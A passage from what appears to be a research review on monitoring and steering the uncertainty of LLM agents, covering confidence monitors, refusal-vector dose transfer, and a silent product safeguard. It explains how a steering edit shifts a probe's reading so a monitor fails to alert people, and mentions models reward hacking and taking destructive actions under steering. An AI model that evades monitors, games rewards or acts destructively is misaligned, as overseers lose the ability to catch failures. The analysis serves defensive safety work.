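The average gain is 7.8 points, but Qwen in ALFWorld accounts for almost half of it. The average across the other ten results is 4.9 points. VoS beat the strongest of five earlier uncertainty-triggered methods in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and it still came first in 10 after the researchers subtracted the change from re-running alone. Limiting the interruptions also mattered, since interrupting every AppWorld run once lowered Qwen's score by 9.9 points.

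The monitor needs the model's token probabilities, which rules out closed models whose providers don't return them. Stated confidence is a poor substitute, because Gemma reported full confidence at 86% of its steps. On AppWorld, a monitor that used only stated confidence gained at most about a third as much as VoS. The training data are also specific to each agent, task and kind of message. The operator can restart a finished run only if they can restore the environment, which is easy in a simulated shop but impossible once the agent has sent an email.

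A monitor can also take activations as its input. *From Actions to Understanding* used linear probes to distinguish successful steps from failing ones in two text environments, but it offers only preliminary evidence that steering along the same directions helps. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating to earn a reward. Neither study shows whether a probe for uncertainty would identify better moments to intervene than token probabilities do.

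*Agentic Control in Variational Language Models* (Ruffenach, 2026) describes a model designed to make its uncertainty easier to measure. Some of its internal units draw random values, so repeated passes over the same text give different predictions. A controller computes one score from the spread of the predictions, the disagreement between passes and how often the top prediction changes. It compares that score with three thresholds to determine whether the model answers, computes further, retrieves more context or abstains.

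In a test on 200 examples, the system answered 180 and got 17.8% of those right. The task was to predict the next token of a story, with a small model built on GPT-2's word embeddings, so the result is weak evidence about agents that use tools. It is also doubtful that the controller improved on answering every example directly. Ruffenach scores the system as accuracy over all 200 examples minus 0.02 times average cost, which gives 0.160 − 0.02 × 2.76, or 0.105. Answering directly has a cost of 1, so it would need an accuracy of only 12.5% to match this score, and the model's accuracy on its validation data without the controller was about 16.6%.

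### Editing the deployed agent

In practice, only a model's developer or someone running an open-weight model can edit its activations. Steering with vectors that represent something other than uncertainty can have large effects on agents. One such vector corrected most of a web agent's attempts to use page elements that did not exist. Yap (2026) steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B across 1,800 agent runs and found that an autonomy vector changed the agent's behaviour by about one standard deviation.

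An operator could choose the dose in ordinary chat, where tests are quick, but that dose may not work in the agent. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) tested this for refusal by steering six models either to refuse requests or to stop refusing. The models received about 200 requests in single-turn chat and the same requests in a ReAct framework, where an agent alternates between reasoning, calling tools and reading the results. The tools returned fixed dummy results.

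For each setting, Pinto measured how often the model showed the intended behaviour at a range of doses and fitted an S-shaped curve. The midpoint of the curve is the dose at which the edit has half its full effect. The table gives the midpoints for vectors that induce refusal, but doses are not comparable between models.

| Model | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in the agent | Agent midpoint as a share of chat |
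|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |

A dose taken from chat would therefore be much too strong for two of these agents, about right for one and somewhat weak for Llama. The vectors still worked in the agents, since the fitted curves levelled off at nearly the same height as in chat.

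Comparing the agent with chat at a single dose can't reveal this pattern. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect in the agent was 10 times the effect in chat at one dose and 0.84 times at another. The shifted curve explains the large ratio, because a low dose is enough to affect the agent but has little effect in chat. At a high dose, both effects are close to their maximum. Pinto advises measuring the whole curve in the setting where the model will run.

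The evidence that the required dose can rise is weaker than the evidence that it can fall. It comes from Llama alone, and the uncertainty interval for Llama's shift included zero when Pinto left out the highest doses of the vector, where its effect was no longer distinguishable from that of random vectors. The cause of the shifts is also unclear. Activations were 9 to 14% shorter in the agent setting, which makes the same dose a relatively larger push, but this difference is too small to explain a 38% drop in the required dose.

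The excluded case of OLMo-2-7B shows the danger of too high a dose. In the agent, the refusal vector seemed almost perfectly effective at a dose of 30, but only 23% of the outputs were coherent. At 43, about 1% were coherent and the measured effect had vanished. An operator who looked only at refusals among the readable outputs would have picked a dose that made most of the agent's outputs incoherent.

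No one seems to have published such curves for an uncertainty vector. Rahn and colleagues avoided the change from chat to agent by building and testing EAST inside the button game. Moving their vector from that game to an agent that edits files would change the setting at least as much, so there is no particular reason to use the dose of 2 there.

Steering at the wrong strength may also produce a different behaviour from the one intended. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Because the vector was trained to do this, the result doesn't show that ordinary vectors behave this way, but it does show that a direction's meaning can change with its strength. A direction may also work less reliably after the model is changed. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale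 Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, found that a direction that controlled cognitive biases in an instruction-tuned model did not transfer cleanly to a version trained to reason.

Instead of a fixed dose, an operator can limit how far each edit changes the model's next-token probabilities. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) uses this approach for agents. At each token, it picks the largest dose α from a preset list for which

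D(P ‖ Pα) ≤ ε

Here P is the next-token distribution without the edit, Pα is the distribution with it, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and ε is the limit.

This protects the text from breaking down, but it may block the edits that matter most for exploration. Suppose an agent is about to name a button and the limit on divergence is 0.1. Moving its probabilities from 60/40 to 50/50 gives a divergence of 0.02, which is within the limit, but moving them from 99/1 to 50/50 gives 0.64 and would be blocked. The rule would therefore allow an edit that makes an undecided agent slightly less certain, but block one that makes an agent reconsider a choice it had already made. An edit earlier in the agent's reasoning might stay within the limit by changing the choice through many small steps.

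### Known use in products

No company is publicly known to edit a deployed agent's representation of uncertainty. The nearest known case is a hidden safeguard against using Claude Fable 5 to develop competing frontier models. Anthropic described it in the model's system card when it released the model on June 9, 2026. Willison (2026) quotes the passage, which lists steering vectors, changed prompts and light retraining among the methods for making the model less effective at such work. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

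Two days later Anthropic replaced it. The revised *System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard that passes the request to an Opus model instead, and Anthropic's own apps show the user which model answered. The original text named several possible methods, so it is unclear whether Anthropic ever applied a steering vector to a customer's request. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* objects that the original, silent safeguard plausibly conflicted with Anthropic's published commitment that Claude either helps as well as it can or makes clear where it is not doing so. Secretly editing an agent's representation of uncertainty would raise a similar problem, because users who rely on the agent's hesitation as a warning would not know that someone had reduced it.

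### Edits that change the monitor's reading

An operator might want to combine an edit with a monitor. No published study seems to have tested the combination for uncertainty, but the algebra shows a problem. Suppose a linear probe reads uncertainty from an activation z as

s = w · z + c

where w holds the probe's weights and c is a constant. If the operator adds βu to the same activation, the reading becomes

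s + β(w · u)

The edit therefore shifts the reading, s, by a fixed amount whatever the agent's actual situation. If a monitor alerts a person when s exceeds 2, and an edit lowers s by 1.5 to make a hesitant agent more decisive, a run that would have scored 3 now scores 1.5 and the monitor does not alert anyone. An edit that raised s would cause false alarms.

Subtracting β(w · u) from the probe's output restores the original reading only at the edited layer and token. Later layers transform the added vector in ways that no single correction undoes, and attention carries the edit's effects to later tokens. The edit also affects monitors based on token probabilities, such as VoS, because it must change those probabilities to change the agent's choices. Removing the probe's direction from the steering vector makes w · u zero, but the edit could still alter the signal elsewhere and might no longer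 change the agent's behaviour.

It is safer to read the uncertainty signal at a layer before the edited one, or from an unedited copy of the model run on the same text. The copy requires extra computing, and after several steered turns, even the copy would be processing a history influenced by the edit. At the least, the operator should recalibrate the monitor's threshold with the edit switched on and check how many failures the monitor misses.

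This conflict may become more common as developers rely more on internal signals. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more weight to monitors that read activations, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

### Actions that cannot be undone

In the button game, an agent that explores loses a few points at worst. An agent with access to files, accounts or laboratory equipment can delete data, send messages or use up a sample, and an edit that makes it explore more also makes it take more actions whose effects it doesn't know. The size of this risk for uncertainty edits can only be inferred, because no source reports measuring it.

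Suppose an edit makes an agent try an unfamiliar action on one step in five, and one unfamiliar action in a hundred does permanent damage. The chance of damage is then 0.2% per step. Over n steps, the chance of at least one such accident is

1 − (1 − 0.002)ⁿ

which is about 10% for 50 steps and 63% for 500. Average reward can hide this risk, because most runs look normal and may even improve.

Greater uncertainty could also make an agent pause and check before acting. *Section 4b*, part of an outside summary of Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that steering towards emotions such as calm reduced the model's deliberation and increased destructive actions, while steering towards a cautious or perfectionist persona did the opposite. These tests didn't edit uncertainty itself, so they don't show what such an edit would do. But they suggest that edits that make a hesitant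 agent more decisive need particular care, because its hesitation may be preventing a destructive action.

An operator can limit both risks by using the edit only for actions that can be undone. The agent could explore freely while it reads files, searches or works in a disposable copy of the environment. Before an irreversible action, the software that runs the agent would switch the edit off, remove the reasoning produced under it from the history, and have the model decide again. It would also require that a person approve the action or that the action satisfy a fixed rule. This works only if the software can recognise irreversible actions in advance, so it should treat any action of unknown type as irreversible.
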